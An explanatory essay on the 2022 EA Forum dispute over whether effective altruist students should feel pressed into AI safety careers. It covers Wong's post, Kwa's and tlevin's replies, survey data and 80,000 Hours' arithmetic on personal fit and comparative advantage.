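# "It's OK not to go into AI": the dispute over steering effective altruists toward AI safety

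## What Wong argued in July 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others, and then act on what they find. They donate, choose careers and found organisations with that aim, and many meet in local and university groups. They choose between broad problems, called cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. Effective altruists compare causes as well as looking for good work within them, whereas most charities start from a cause they have already chosen.

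80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, looks for problems that are "especially large in scale, neglected by others, and solvable", as reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026). AI risk has topped its list since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) For years, its profile of the problem dealt mainly with the possibility that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. If that could end in human extinction, few problems would be larger in scale, and few people were working to prevent it. The argument is most persuasive to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter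 most, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Effective altruists never agreed on a single cause. Respondents to the 2022 *EA Survey* rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind (Jamie E and Moss, 2024).

### The post

Ruth Grace Wong is a software engineer who maintained large software systems and spent her free time sewing, laser cutting and once building a fish tank in the shape of an iMac, according to Make:'s *Maker Spotlight*. She worked at Pinterest and visited factories for fun, according to her USENIX speaker biography, *Ruth Grace Wong*. By 2022 she was running EA events in San Francisco every other month. On 14 July 2022 she posted "It's OK not to go into AI (for students)" on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The post received 18 comments and a modest score of 59 points, compared with 492 for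 the most popular post that month.

Wong opens her short post by noting that recent graduates at her events, while introducing themselves, would often explain why they were or weren't working on AI. She doesn't report that anyone had asked them to. She then says that to get things done, the movement needs the ability to identify new cause areas, a diverse set of skills, and knowledge of the world's industries. She thinks people can pick up knowledge that helps with these "at any job", provided they understand the industry well enough to see its most pressing problems and how someone might solve them.

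Wong draws support from two writers outside the movement. She recommends a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming on how to do work that matters, and considers its advice good for almost any job. She also takes from Cal Newport's book *So Good They Can't Ignore You* the idea that the most important factor in success and happiness is getting really good at what you do. Skilled people have a choice of jobs, so they can find one with enough autonomy to make an impact.

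Wong then lists industries where she would like to see effective altruists: food and beverage, manufacturing, agriculture, electronics, pharmaceuticals, supply chains, and infrastructure from public transport to cell towers. She ends the list with any other field that requires knowledge from outside "computer desk work". She argues that people who know these fields would give the movement more tools and a broader idea of what it could attempt.

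Wong's main example is poverty. She wants the movement to go beyond malaria nets and work out how a developing country becomes a developed one, which would take many people on the ground starting businesses and building infrastructure. In a footnote she adds that economic development improves quality of life far more than health programmes do. In another comment on the forum, under the username ruthgrace, she guessed that low-income countries were most likely to reach middle income by founding companies that produce and move physical goods. Her other example is the Covid pandemic. She concedes that it may not have qualified as an extinction risk, but says that limiting the harm required a similar range of skills: people who could make better protective equipment, clean indoor air, build trust between the public and health institutions, and prepare regulators for emergencies.

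Wong cites the movement's funders as evidence that it wants such people. The grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten had backed work on better voting systems and better slaughterhouses. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the movement, had narrower interests, but they still ranged from meat substitutes to criminal justice reform. Wong adds that it was looking for new cause areas, and that same week it was posting entries to a prize competition for new causes on the forum. She concludes that effective altruism is looking for people who are really good at "pretty much anything". She ends by telling readers that it is fine not to go into AI and that they don't need to explain themselves or feel bad about it.

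In a footnote to the opening sentence, Wong mentioned as further evidence a forum post she had seen "fly by", with an estimate that half of highly engaged young longtermists were doing movement building (running groups and events to bring in others). She supposed that many of them wanted to work on AI but didn't feel technical enough.

The estimate is much weaker than the footnote suggests. It came from one college-aged organiser describing her own friends, and she warned that it was probably too high, since an organiser mostly knows other organisers. An organiser in Sweden who replied estimated the share there at 20 to 35 percent among those under 25. The person who had raised the question in the discussion Wong cites shared her suspicion that many young people found AI risk too hard and settled for movement building, but the remedy proposed there was different from hers. The argument was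 that young people without technical training underrated how much they could do directly on AI and biosecurity, through policy work, research or setting up organisations.

### What Wong added in the comments

Two ideas that readers might expect in the post appear only in the comments. One commenter wrote that intending to solve AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) is not the same as making progress on it, and that nobody should take up AI for the status if it wasn't their comparative advantage. A person's comparative advantage is, roughly, the job in which they add most given what the others in the group are doing. Wong agreed warmly. Even if many people think AI is the most important problem, she wrote, "I would expect only a small minority to have a comparative advantage". She worried that students who felt obliged to work on it were setting themselves up for burnout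 and failure, and that this sense of obligation kept them from trying different roles and finding out what they were good at.

A commenter suggested that Wong had missed a reason for staying out of AI, that a person may think the risk is wildly overblown. Wong added in her reply that she personally thought enough people were probably working on AI already. She said she had left this out of the post because she feared downvotes, and had limited the post to a claim she thought everybody could accept, that people shouldn't feel bad about not working on AI.

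The published post therefore leaves out some of what Wong believed. She also had broader doubts about how the movement set priorities. On the Progress Forum, a site about economic and technological progress, she asked the economist Eli Dourado whether it was good or bad for a movement to have specific cause priorities that its members tend to follow, and gave effective altruism as an example.

### Pressure, advice and permission

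Wong claims that students feel pressure to work on AI, that many of them should do something else, and that nobody has to explain why they stay out of the field. These claims are easy to confuse, but her premises support some better than others.

The pressure is real enough, I think most readers of the thread would grant, but her own observation does little to establish it.

She reports a habit of speech. People at a gathering where many work on AI may mention it because it is the common topic, and some of the graduates she describes were explaining why they did work on it. San Francisco is also unusual, and Wong suspected that people who put AI far above everything else were more common there than in London. Another commenter, who had met members working on a dozen different problems, had only just had a first conversation in which someone volunteered doubts about going into AI. One person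 in the thread who worked on AI safety sometimes apologised for it because so many others seemed to be working on it too.

Other sources offer better evidence. A commenter of college age was "a bit overwhelmed" by the focus on AI among student members and would have liked to explore biosecurity and nuclear security, but saw mostly openings in AI safety. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee, who had recently resigned as president of Columbia University's group, wrote that every highly engaged member he knew had converged on AI safety as the most pressing problem. Either good arguments or pressure can produce such convergence, though Banerjee listed it among the "epistemic problems" of student groups. In an undated forum comment, Baik described people from various careers who feared AI and felt pressured to pivot.

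The surveys are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that 35 percent of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30 percent called global health and poverty one. Highly engaged members rated AI higher than less engaged members did, so a student who becomes more involved in a group will probably meet more people who put AI first. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that, among members who gave a reason for being dissatisfied with the movement, 16 percent named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important one. A person can make that complaint without having felt pushed towards a job. Wong's confession about downvotes may be the most direct evidence in the thread, since it shows an organiser holding back an opinion about AI while writing a post to reassure others.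 But it concerns pressure on what people say rather than on which careers they choose.

The post falls short on the harder question of whether many students should do something else. A movement's need for variety is a fact about the group. If a movement of a thousand people would do best with fifty who know agriculture, that doesn't help a graduate choose until she knows how many the movement already has, how good she would be at the work, and what she would do otherwise. If there are already sixty, the need for variety is a reason for her not to join them. It would also be a reason to go into AI if the movement had too few people working on it.

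Wong's remark that any job can supply useful knowledge doesn't complete her argument. It depends on people asking what their industry's most pressing problems are, and plenty of people spend years in an industry without doing so. Those who do ask must still get what they learn to someone who can act on it. Newport's advice, as she reports it, doesn't favor any field, so a student could follow it by getting really good at AI safety. The poverty example supports another cause area, but to move a student who has been persuaded about AI, Wong would need to compare the two, which she doesn't attempt. A poor country's need for businesses and roads also doesn't show how much one more effective altruist would add to the work of the many people who already build them.

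The grants also prove less than she wants. They show that funders would pay for particular projects in many fields, each of which had to win its money, but not that funders wanted anyone who was good at anything. Criminal justice reform was an awkward example because members were arguing over it that summer. *Link post for 2022 July EA Updates* (2022) lists a critical review of Open Philanthropy's spending on it by the researcher Nuño Sempere. Wong later published a long piece on how to judge that spending.

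The main support for Wong's advice comes from her comments, where she suggests that few students have a comparative advantage in AI and that AI already has enough people. If both are true, most students should look elsewhere. But Wong offers both as hunches, and others in the movement flatly disagreed about the numbers. Two weeks before her post, *AI Safety University Groups* had argued that the field needed many more people and that universities were a major source of them. Three weeks after it, simeon_c and Dawn (2022), in *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, urged longtermists, with more than 75 percent confidence, to strongly consider working on AI directly or on things that would improve its development. As their broad wording shows, the dispute depends heavily on what counts as AI work. A small minority may be suited to technical research while a much larger group could do something useful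 in policy or communications, and Wong doesn't specify which kind of work her estimate covers.

The permission in Wong's last line has decent support as a rule for conversation. If students who feel obliged to explain themselves burn out or stop exploring, organisers do well not to demand an explanation. But a person who owes strangers no explanation can still need a good reason for the choice, and nothing in the post shows that students can do without one. Hamming is an odd source of support for the rule, because in his best-known talk he describes asking chemists over lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they were working on other things. Wong chose the permission because she expected everyone to accept it, but Thomas Kwa, her most forceful critic in the thread, refused to grant it.

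## Does anyone need a reason for not working on AI?

Kwa agreed with Wong that some people shouldn't go into AI. He objected to the idea that they can stay out without a good reason, and to show where he stood he set out four statements, each stricter than the one before:

1. AI safety is an important problem.
2. Every effective altruist should work on AI safety or have a good reason not to.
3. Effective altruists should name their cause area when they introduce themselves and, if it isn't AI, give their reason.
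4. Everybody should work on AI safety, and no excuse will do.

Kwa said he would defend something between the second and the third. His last paragraph argued partly for the third. He wrote that giving a cause and a reason is a natural way to introduce yourself, that it makes people have a reason, and that it tells listeners a lot when half the people at an event work on AI safety. He later added a note withdrawing that paragraph. His remaining demand is about how people choose, which is compatible with Wong's view that nobody owes strangers an explanation, but the two still disagree about the student who has no explanation to give.

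Kwa bases the demand for a reason on a general principle about people who want to improve the world as much as they can. They are looking for the best option open to them, within limits such as patchy information and other commitments, so they should know why they pass over any notable option. Kwa counts work on AI safety, technical or not, as a notable option with good reasons behind it, so anyone who turns it down needs better reasons for doing something else.

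### The arithmetic

Kwa tested this on Wong's own example, turning a poor country into a developed one. He multiplied the size of a problem by a person's traction on it, meaning how much progress they could make relative to its size. Malawi has 0.25 percent of the world's people, so he treated its development as a problem 400 times smaller than human extinction. Someone with 100 times more traction on Malawi than on AI would then have a quarter (100/400) of the impact she could have in AI safety.

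The world has about 8 billion people and Malawi about 20 million. Suppose a researcher could remove one billionth of the threat of extinction, which is equivalent to saving eight lives. With 100 times the traction on Malawi, she could do one ten-millionth of the work of developing it, which is equivalent to giving two people a rich country's standard of living. She would need 400 times the traction to do as much good in Malawi, assuming that saving a life and ending a person's poverty count equally. Kwa wrote that many people should stay out of AI safety because they have such advantages elsewhere.

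This calculation ignores the chance that the AI catastrophe never happens, whereas Malawi's poverty already exists. If the risk is 10 percent, roughly the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, the expected size of the AI problem falls by a factor of ten. Malawi's problem is then only 40 times smaller, and 100 times the traction makes it the better choice by two and a half to one. If we count only people alive today, AI is the better choice only if the risk is above 25 percent.

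Counting future generations can reverse the result again. At a 10 percent risk, AI and poverty come out equal if extinction is two and a half times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and anyone who gives real weight to later generations will think it much worse than that. Kwa evidently does. One of the excuses he accepts is having 100 times more traction on making all of Africa as rich as the United States. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so by number of people affected, that person would do about 18 times more good there than in AI. Yet Kwa also requires her to hold a person-affecting view, on which it is no loss if future people never come to exist, and to expect advanced AI late enough for her work to matter before it arrives. His real estimate of the gap between AI and poverty is therefore much larger than 400.

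Kwa says that on "most reasonable moral views," preventing extinction is more than 100 times as important as raising living standards for 0.25 percent of humanity. That is plausible when the extinction is certain. But choosing a career on that basis requires premises that effective altruists disagree about. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents fell into two camps on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most. On average, they were neutral about accepting a higher chance of achieving nothing in exchange for a better expected result, which is the tradeoff someone makes by working on a billionth of a problem.

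Traction is the hardest number to estimate. A 21-year-old student has little idea whether she would be 10 or 1,000 times more effective in one field than in another, and her best choice of field depends on which figure is right.

### Which reasons count

Kwa rejected several other reasons besides a hundredfold advantage in Malawi. He argued that wanting to expand what the movement thinks possible, which was Wong's hope for her industrial experts, isn't enough unless the expected value beats that of known causes. He cited the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's argument that an undiscovered cause is unlikely to be larger than AI risk, which may determine what kind of civilisation spreads through the galaxy. Having a degree in something other than mathematics or computer science isn't a sufficient reason either, because present skills don't fully determine a person's comparative advantage. He also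 rejected never having thought about the arguments, because an excuse doesn't change the consequences of a choice.

Most of the reasons Kwa accepted take some work to arrive at. One person might have tried three kinds of AI safety research, been "worse than useless" at all of them, and also have reasons for not doing longtermist community building. Another might have 100 times more traction on biological risks but think them 20 times smaller than AI risk, which makes that work five times better. A third could become the best in the world at something but only a mediocre organiser in AI safety. A fourth might think that preventing suffering matters most, and prefer relieving it now to a small chance of preventing extinction. Kwa gave these as examples of sufficient reasons and didn't say that a weaker one would always fail.

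He was strictest with people who find the case for AI risk unconvincing. He argued that they should write up their objections instead of just doing something else, because if they are right, the movement is wasting a great deal of effort and should move billions of dollars. He would accept a sceptic who had spent the last month building the strongest version of her case.

This asks too much of most sceptics. Kwa's own arithmetic already allows for doubt, because someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller than he does should divide his estimate of the problem's size by a thousand. He pointed out that alignment work might still make sense at a 10 percent chance that the arguments are right, at least for someone with a comparative advantage in it, but that only shows that doubt has to be fairly strong to justify working on something else. Writing up objections is a separate project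 with its own expected value. The first good critique might redirect a lot of money, but the twentieth, by an unknown graduate, probably won't.

A commenter asked whether the duty also applied to global health, where the movement spent much more, so that everyone who doubted its strategy there would have to justify not writing an essay about it. Kwa called the question thought-provoking, but his answer set conditions that not every sceptic would meet. He said writing such an essay would be among the best things he could do if AI safety were short of money and he thought the global health money should move there. In general, he said, it depended on how well a person writes.

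### Starting at the top of the list

On 30 June 2022, two weeks before Wong's post, the forum user tlevin made a similar argument that better accounts for a student not knowing her own abilities. He estimated that only 100 to 200 people worldwide did technical AI safety research full-time, and that many who could be good at it had never seriously tried it. Kwa was among the people he thanked for comments.

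He argued that people can't know whether they would be very good at something until they try it. Careers differ enormously in impact, so he advised people to start with the one that would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and to move on to the next only on good evidence. He ranked technical AI safety research first. He was about 70 percent confident that more than half of effective altruists early in their careers should try it for a few months, by reading, taking a course or summarising existing research. Anyone who was bored and miserable could quit.

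A student can act on this without knowing her traction to within a factor of 100. tlevin also listed reasons to skip the trial, such as scoring below 700 in math on the SAT (the American college admissions test) after studying reasonably hard, or having good reason to expect to be exceptional at something else. He thought people were too quick to use such reasons, comparing themselves with the cleverest people they knew in the field, concluding that their advantage must lie elsewhere, and settling on whatever they were already better at than their friends.

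But a commenter called Locke_USA persuaded tlevin that for someone heading into policy, such a trial could do more harm than good if it meant months of teaching herself machine learning, and he struck out or softened several claims. In May 2023 he added a note at the top saying that he no longer endorsed the conclusion, because governance now seemed more tractable to him and alignment research less so. He now thought that most effective altruists early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work or advocacy, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. He stood by much of the reasoning, especially the advice to choose the most important problem and rule it out only for good reason.

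So tlevin's rule still stood eleven months later, but it led to a different answer. In June 2022, a student who turned down technical research would have needed an excuse, and by May 2023 tlevin himself was giving most students one. His change of mind is a reason to keep the trials short and not to treat any particular job as the default.

In an August 2022 post, simeon_c and Dawn wanted fewer exceptions. They expected few longtermists who put impact first to be able to cite poor fit as a reason for not working on AI, because they thought even most biologists could find useful work connected with it.

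### Who has to explain, and when

The commenter who raised global health also questioned whether AI should have a special status. Some people see AI safety as the best thing anyone could do, but others see their own causes the same way, and the commenter didn't want any of these causes to become one that everyone else must justify not working on. Kwa conceded that he was unsure how far he wanted AI safety to be the default. But he thought people should have a reason for not doing each of the ten or so best things they could do, and that AI safety would be on the list for many of them.

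That rule is much more even-handed, because a student who has chosen AI should also be able to say why she isn't working on pandemics or factory farming. In practice, students seem to have seen it applied one-sidedly. Banerjee, the former Columbia organiser, wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that when he told people he might not prioritise AI safety, the burden of proof fell on him, while those who did prioritise it didn't have to offer evidence. He wanted experienced members to ask newcomers more often why they took AI seriously.

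Whether someone needs to give a reason also depends on the setting. The same commenter assumed that people who work on something think it is the best use of their abilities, and he didn't see it as his job to make them prove it unless they wanted career advice. At a meetup in San Diego, he had asked a dentist out of curiosity how he chose dentistry, and found the dentist's reasoning excellent.

Kwa replied that most people's choices are not so well justified. He guessed that the median EA Survey respondent could learn of something at least 10 percent better to do by talking for an hour with a top community builder. He called this a crux, meaning he would change his mind about the larger question if it proved false.

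If Kwa is right, the hour is well spent. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, so a 10 percent improvement is worth about 8,000 hours of work. Even if only one conversation in a hundred led to such an improvement, the average gain would be 80 hours per conversation. But Kwa offered no data for the guess, and finding someone a career that is 10 percent better does not show that she belongs in AI.

The commenter mostly agreed that people could do better, but thought Kwa had the wrong occasion in mind. At the movement's conferences people meet for a few minutes at a time, and it is dispiriting when one meeting after another turns into advice, with a hint that "you're probably doing something wrong". Many people had told him this had happened to them, and it often left them less interested in the movement. He was happy to ask probing questions in an hour-long conversation, and hoped the other person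 would challenge him in return. Between them, he and Kwa arrived at an approach I think most organisers would find sensible, which is to ask hard questions of people who have time to answer and want the help, and otherwise to be curious.

Kwa's rule has another drawback, which he didn't address. Doubters who find the questioning tiresome can leave or keep quiet. One commenter worried that sceptics about AI already felt unwelcome, which would damage the movement's thinking even if the sceptics were wrong. Another, who welcomed the growing interest in AI, argued that the less free people feel to explore objections, the more a group selects for members who will believe things without thinking hard. The same commenter added that people with no view yet should feel comfortable saying so. A college-aged member was wary of passing on arguments about AI to newcomers without fully understanding the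 arguments.

Banerjee described an example of this selection from an introductory course he ran. In the last week he asked his five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety, though neither of those two had any background in AI. He pushed those two to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and didn't follow up with the other three. Nobody had to argue with the three or ask for their reasons. Banerjee was writing about one university, admitted his tone was more aggressive than he had intended, and suspected he was overstating how much course leaders sway people. But his account of his own actions is good evidence that an organiser can filter a group by opinion without meaning to.

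Some people opt out before joining effective altruism. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes a student who liked its ideas and still used them when she faced large ethical questions. She didn't join because she had the impression that the movement was "a bit totalising" and that she couldn't be only partly involved.

### How common is the pressure?

Surveys of members can show how many are unhappy with the movement's emphasis, but they are a poor way to measure pressure on careers. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* covers a survey that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Of 398 respondents, 304 wrote down reasons for being dissatisfied, which the researchers sorted into categories. Sixteen percent of those 304, or about 49 people, complained about the focus on AI and related causes. The question was open-ended,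 so they raised the subject unprompted, which makes the figure more impressive than if the same share had ticked a box. But people who wrote reasons were less satisfied than those who didn't. More respondents objected to the movement's leadership than to its focus on AI and related causes.

In the full 2024 EA Survey, people who rated AI risk higher tended to be more satisfied with the community. For global health, satisfaction was highest among people who gave the cause middling priority and lower among its keenest advocates. Yet people's expectation of still being involved in three years hardly varied with how they rated either cause. This is weak evidence against a large exodus of people who care most about poverty, because anyone who had already left didn't take the survey.

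Causes matter to whether people join. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that, in a round with about 3,000 respondents, 31.5 percent thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if the community hadn't been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. A group that seems to offer only AI could lose people like these before they ever take a survey.

The effective altruism movement may seem more united than it is. In a 2024 survey, respondents said on average that they would give about 37 percent of the movement's resources to present-day human causes, 35 percent to longtermist ones and 24 percent to animals. Highly engaged members would give 39 percent to longtermist causes and 30 percent to present-day human ones, while less engaged members would give 30 percent to longtermist causes and 46 percent to present-day human ones, so the most committed members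 aren't typical. A single survey can't show whether involvement changed the committed members' minds or whether people who disagreed drifted away.

Cameron Berg and his colleagues found a similar gap between what the community seems to think and what its members think when they surveyed about 250 active members from more than ten cause areas. Support for longtermism was lukewarm and divided, which surprised the researchers, who had hoped for more. Participants were surprised too, and many had predicted quite different results. People who misjudge their own community's views have probably not heard all of them. Wong, for example, had left her doubts about AI out of her post.

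By 2026 the complaint had changed. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours who was starting a project to revive in-person groups, posted a defence of effective altruism as a way of thinking about how to do good, whatever conclusions people reach. In the most substantial objection beneath it, a member who works outside AI wrote that such members now gained less from the community, professionally and socially, than in 2022. At conferences, the commenter said, they spent their time describing their work to people who could rarely help with it and sometimes looked down on it. Forethought, a research group that had once funded doctoral students from many fields to study global priorities, now concentrated on the arrival of superintelligent AI.

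The same member said that funding for other causes had "dried up", but another commenter showed that this was wrong. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had added $175 million for 2026 to an existing $100 million for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. The careers organisation Probably Good had listed 148 roles on its job board in four days, and only ten were explicitly in AI safety. The member conceded the overstatement but said that fellowships and small grants for individuals still felt much scarcer than five years before. Reardon accepted part of the complaint. He wrote that the people who controlled the movement's programmes for developing talent had mostly lost interest in views that didn't put AI first, though they still invited speakers on other causes. He promised to judge people by how thoughtful and ambitious they were, not by whether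 they agreed with him.

This critic wrote that many members working on other problems agreed that AI was the most important issue of the time, and that the average college student who discovers effective altruism today should focus on it. A third commenter strongly disagreed, finding the case for AI risk speculative and the field already crowded with applicants. The critic then explained that the advice was for the average student, so many should still do other things, and that it covered policy, biological risks and issues unrelated to extinction.

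The critic and others like them stayed out of AI because they had doctorates, contacts and jobs in other fields and didn't plan to start from scratch. Many had built those careers by following the movement's advice of a decade earlier. Kwa's test allows that reason, since years of specialised experience can make a person far more effective in one field than in another. The critic had thought about the question, accepted the importance of AI and had a good reason for not working on it, but still felt that the community had little left to offer.

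## What personal fit and comparative advantage imply

Kwa's test lets people stay out of AI if they would be good enough at something else. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, had published a simple way of working out how good that is in September 2021. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines a person's fit for a job as her long-term productivity in it divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. An average worker therefore has a fit of 1, and someone who would get twice as much done has a fit of 2. Todd multiplies this number by the value of the job:

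total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

In his example, a person expects to be average in job A and in the top 30 percent in job B, where the top 30 percent produce twice as much as the average. Suppose the average worker does 15 units of good in A and 10 in B. She would do 15 in A and 10 × 2 = 20 in B, so she should take B, although A is usually the more valuable job. If A's average were 20, twice B's, she would do the same amount of good in either job, and if it were higher, she should take A.

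This gives a general rule. The better-fitting job B wins only if

fit for B ÷ fit for A > average impact of A ÷ average impact of B

A student who says she would be excellent at B has given only one of the four numbers. If she would be equally excellent at A, her talent doesn't favor either job, and the more valuable one is the better choice. That may happen often if, as 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) argues, fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause.

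Fit can also matter more than the formula suggests. Someone who would be average at a job may displace an equally good applicant, while a top performer is harder to replace. Success in almost any field also brings connections, credibility and money, which someone can later use to work on a more important problem. Todd mentions Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear energy after experts told her they were afraid to do so themselves. 80,000 Hours doesn't normally recommend modelling, but Todd thinks it could be the right choice for someone who fits it well enough.

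### How far fit can outweigh a bigger problem

People's productivity differs enormously in some kinds of work and only moderately in others. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) summarises Todd and Max Daniel's review of the research, and *Personal fit* quotes an older study of expert performance. Dividing a group's share of the output by its share of the people gives its members' average output as a multiple of the overall average.

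| Group | Share of output | Output per person (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% in many regular jobs | about 25% | 2.5 |
| Top 1% in many regular jobs | 3–4% | 3–4 |
| Top 10% in the study of experts | about 50% | 5 |
| Bottom 50% in the study of experts | about 15% | 0.3 |
| Top 1% of founders in a start-up programme | 80% of equity | 80 |

Kwa's examples assumed that AI risk was 20 times bigger than biological risks and 400 times bigger than poverty in Malawi. Someone who would be average in AI safety and in the top 1 percent of an ordinary profession has a fit ratio of 3 or 4, far too low to offset either gap. A researcher in the top tenth of her own field who would be in the bottom half in AI safety has a ratio of about 17 (5 ÷ 0.3), still below 20. A top founder who would be an equally weak AI researcher has a ratio of about 270, which is above 20 but below 400.

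The founders' figure also overstates what anyone could have known in advance, because it comes from looking back at the winners. As 80,000 Hours points out, a lottery has very unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance of winning.

Personal fit most easily outweighs a large gap in value between two jobs when the person would be bad at the more valuable one. Someone with a fit of 0.04 for AI safety needs only average fit for another job to overcome a gap of 20. No gap is large enough to make AI safety research the better choice for Kwa's imaginary person, who is worse than useless at it.

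Wong's case may be stronger than Kwa's figures of 20 and 400 suggest. They compare the sizes of problems, whereas Todd's formula needs the average impact of a job, which also depends on how much progress an ordinary worker can make. Suppose an ordinary entrepreneur in Malawi makes 50 times as much progress on the country's development, relative to the size of the problem, as an ordinary AI safety researcher makes on extinction. The gap then falls from 400 to 8, and a very good fit could close it. Kwa's "traction" combines this advantage, which anyone working in Malawi would have, with the advantages of a particular person. A student using his arithmetic has to estimate the two separately to avoid counting the same advantage twice.

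If causes differ enough in value, fit hardly matters. Michael Dickens made this argument on the EA Forum in November 2020, imagining someone whose special skills were worth as much to cause B as a donation of $100 million a year. If cause A were more than a million times better, she would do more good by taking a minimum-wage job and giving A $100 a year. Dickens doubted that causes differ so much and concluded that people should pay attention to fit. A commenter objected that even if some longtermists are wrong to talk of differences of 10³⁰, causes could still differ by 100 or 1,000 times, enough to outweigh nearly any difference in fit. The figures in the table support the commenter. When options differ by only two or five times, as jobs within a cause commonly do, fit often determines which is better.

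### How poorly people can predict their fit

All of this assumes that a student knows her fit, and she mostly doesn't. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, part of its current career guide, uses a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues of how well different methods predict job performance. Structured interviews did best, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 would make a method useless and 1 would make it perfect. Short samples of the actual work scored 0.33 and matching people's interests to a job 0.24. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to trusting one's gut, scored 0.19, and years of experience 0.07. Another 80,000 Hours article, from a series the organisation stopped updating in 2023, puts the best predictors at about 0.5 to 0.65. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier estimates had over-corrected for flaws in the data, so that range now looks too high.

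A correlation of 0.4 should make people much more modest about how well they expect to perform. If a test with that correlation places a student at the 90th percentile of applicants, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, her expected performance is only at about the 70th percentile. Todd's example assumes performance in the top 30 percent, which she could expect only if she tested in about the top 10 percent.

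The guide adds that these studies cover only the first couple of years in a job, and that longer forecasts are probably worse. But everyone studied had applied for the job, so the studies left out the most obvious misfits. A student who has struggled through every mathematics course she has taken can judge her prospects in technical research better than a correlation of 0.4 would imply. Science is also somewhat more predictable than most work. 80,000 Hours reports that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, predict later publications, and that early-career performance predicts lifetime output even after allowing for luck. A small improvement matters in such fields because moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output.

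Since introspection works badly, 80,000 Hours tells people to test their options, starting with the cheapest tests. The ladder in the current guide has one more step than the one in the older article:

1. Read about the field and ask a language model what the jobs are like (2–5 hours).
2. Speak to someone who works in it (2 hours).
3. Ask a friend for an outside view (2 hours).
4. Speak to three more people in the field and read a book or two (20 hours).
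5. Do a project, volunteer or apply for jobs (1–4 weeks).
6. Only then commit to an internship, a work placement or graduate study (2–24 months).

A person can stop when her best guess stops changing or when she has used up the time she set aside. The first four steps take less than 30 hours. tlevin's few months of technical AI safety belong among the last steps, and many students could find out from the earlier ones whether to attempt them. The guide also recommends applying for lots of jobs as an experiment, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work.

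The uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the forum debate. A student who doesn't "feel technical" can't dismiss AI safety on that basis, and an organiser who has known her for an hour doesn't know enough to tell her that she would be good at it. The guide warns against ruling out a career because of a few early failures, but also says 80,000 Hours would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it.

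People can also easily skew such an uncertain estimate of fit toward work they already like. Joris (2024), in *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, described newcomers at an event who wanted to work on climate change or gender equality. They had studied the subject and felt motivated, so they concluded that their fit was excellent and that the work must be the best thing they could do. Joris advised people to find high-impact options first and consider fit second, as Todd also does. One reply defended the newcomers, arguing that motivation and existing roots in a field are a big part of fit, and that someone who switches to AI without enthusiasm has to compete with people who already have the expertise and find it easier to work hard. Another reply pointed out that people who study the inner workings of AI models because they already liked doing so rarely get Joris's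 warning.

### Carlie and Dave

Fit compares a person with everyone else who might take the job. In a group that divides work among its members, what the others do also matters. Todd gives an example with two people and two jobs in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (80,000 Hours, August 2018). The numbers are units of impact.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
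|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. But suppose the group needs only one person in each job, and a second would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8 units, compared with 2 + 4 = 6 if they swap. So Dave should do research, because he gives up only 3 units by leaving outreach, while Carlie would give up 5. This is true even though he is worse at research than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie. Research is also the poorer fit for him, since he is half as productive as she is in research and 57 percent as productive in outreach.

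Todd calls outreach Dave's single-player advantage, the job in which he would do the most good if nobody coordinated. Research is his comparative advantage, the best job for him when people can coordinate. The two advantages are likely to differ under three conditions.

The first is that extra people in a role add less and less, or that roles depend on one another. Marketing is worthless without events to market, and charity workers need donors to pay them. In a second version of the example there are 30 Carlies, who each produce 3 units in direct work or earn $4 to donate, and 30 Daves, who each produce 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. The Daves should be the ones who donate, even though they earn less. Their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves, who together produce only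 60.

The group also has to respond to what its members do. If Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie should do research, because 2 units are better than none. And the group's mix of skills has to differ from the mix it needs. If half the jobs are in research but 70 percent of the members are best suited to it, some of them should do something else.

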